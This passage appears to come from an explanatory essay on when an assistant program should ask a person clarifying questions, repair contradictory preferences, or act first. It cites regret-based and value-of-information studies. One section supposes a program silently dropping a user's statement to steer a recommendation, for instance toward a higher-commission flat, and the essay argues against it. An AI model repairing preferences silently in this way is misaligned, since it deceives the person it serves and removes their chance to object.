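The two rules can give different results. If asking the full question loses 10 points, the program should act under the value-of-information rule but keep asking under the regret rule. Ash's maximum regret of 30 comes from a possibility with a probability of only 10%, but the regret rule doesn't use probabilities. This makes the rule useful when the program has no good probability estimates, but it can lead to unnecessary questions. In one experiment reported in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision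 Processes* (2012), a program found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that it was nearly optimal. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the standard method limits the regret that remains after the questions, but doesn't limit the number of questions in advance.

Using regret with contradictory statements requires an assumption about errors, because no set of scores fits all the statements. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) suggests allowing a fixed share of a person's comparisons to be wrong. If at most a third of Dana's statements are wrong, then exactly one is wrong, which gives the three rows in the table.

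Near-ties are another reason to stop asking early. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, observe that it may take many questions to identify the better of two almost equal options, although either would be nearly as good a choice. In their simulations, the program stopped once it calculated at least a 90% probability that its choice was within 5% of the best. This avoided 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons it could have asked for. At most 9.5% of the runs that stopped this way chose an option more than 5% worse than the best, so the rule was about as reliable as intended.

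Dong and colleagues' rule also takes the stakes into account. In a guessing game, they gave 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 points for a correct medical diagnosis, so the same improvement in accuracy could justify a question about a diagnosis but not one about an animal. Across four kinds of task and several penalties per question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on a language model to estimate the probabilities, and it considers only the next question, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be useful together but not separately.

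Models that choose equally well can still waste different amounts of a person's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored whole conversations by the model's success minus penalties for its messages and for unhelpful questions. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in when they stopped asking.

The downside of a question also depends on when the program asks it and what else the person is doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts both interruption and delay as downsides. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less attention for the others. The program can reduce the delay by working on something else while it waits, for example by checking when each flat is available.

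### Repairing without asking

A program that decides not to ask can choose an option and leave all the statements in place, as in the calculation that favoured Ash. It needs to repair them only if it has to produce a complete ranking or draw further conclusions from them. It could do so silently, changing a statement without telling the person.

The main argument for silent repair is that it saves users effort. If a music player has contradictory information about two songs, few listeners would want to answer a question about which to play first. Even a notification could be more distracting than the wrong song. Questions can also pressure people or change what they want, as the experiments on revising choices suggest. Some mistakes are also easy to identify, such as a single answer that contradicts many others.

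The argument against it is that choosing a repair can amount to choosing the winner, as it does for Dana. A company that earned more commission on Cedar could adopt a rule that usually dropped s2, and the recommendation would still appear to follow from Dana's preferences. Unless Dana knew that the program had dropped a statement, Dana couldn't object or point out that the program had mistranslated it.

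Low stakes don't fully answer this objection, because a program may reuse the repaired preferences. Suppose it drops a remark about gardens while choosing a hotel for one night. If it later uses the same preferences to choose a flat, the omission could have serious effects. A silent repair is easier to defend if it applies only to the current choice and the program keeps the original statement.

A disclosed, reversible repair is a reasonable compromise. The program acts first, tells the person what it did, and makes the change easy to undo. In Dana's case, it might write:

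> I've put Ash first for now. To make a ranking, I set aside "Cedar is no worse than Ash", because it didn't fit with two other things you said. You can restore it or change the order.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for acting first. Its method compares the value of asking with the value of acting and receiving a correction. When simulated users could correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer total clarifications (questions plus corrections) than the other methods tested. The simulated users were set up to correct any answer that didn't match their intention, which real people may not do.

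The invented scores for Dana's flats show why this matters. Suppose we deduct 2 points for answering the full question and 2 points for correcting a recommendation.

| What the program does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Recommends Ash and gets no correction | 92 |
| Recommends Ash, and Dana corrects half of the mistakes | 95.4 |
| Asks first | 98 |
| Recommends Ash, and Dana corrects every mistake | 98.8 |

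Acting first can be slightly better than asking because Dana has to make an effort only when Ash is the wrong choice. But this advantage disappears if Dana often overlooks the message. A silent repair also makes a correction much less likely.

Disclosure also isn't enough when the action is hard to reverse. The program can put Ash at the top of a shortlist and explain why, since Dana can reorder the list. But it should ask Dana before it pays a deposit on Ash.
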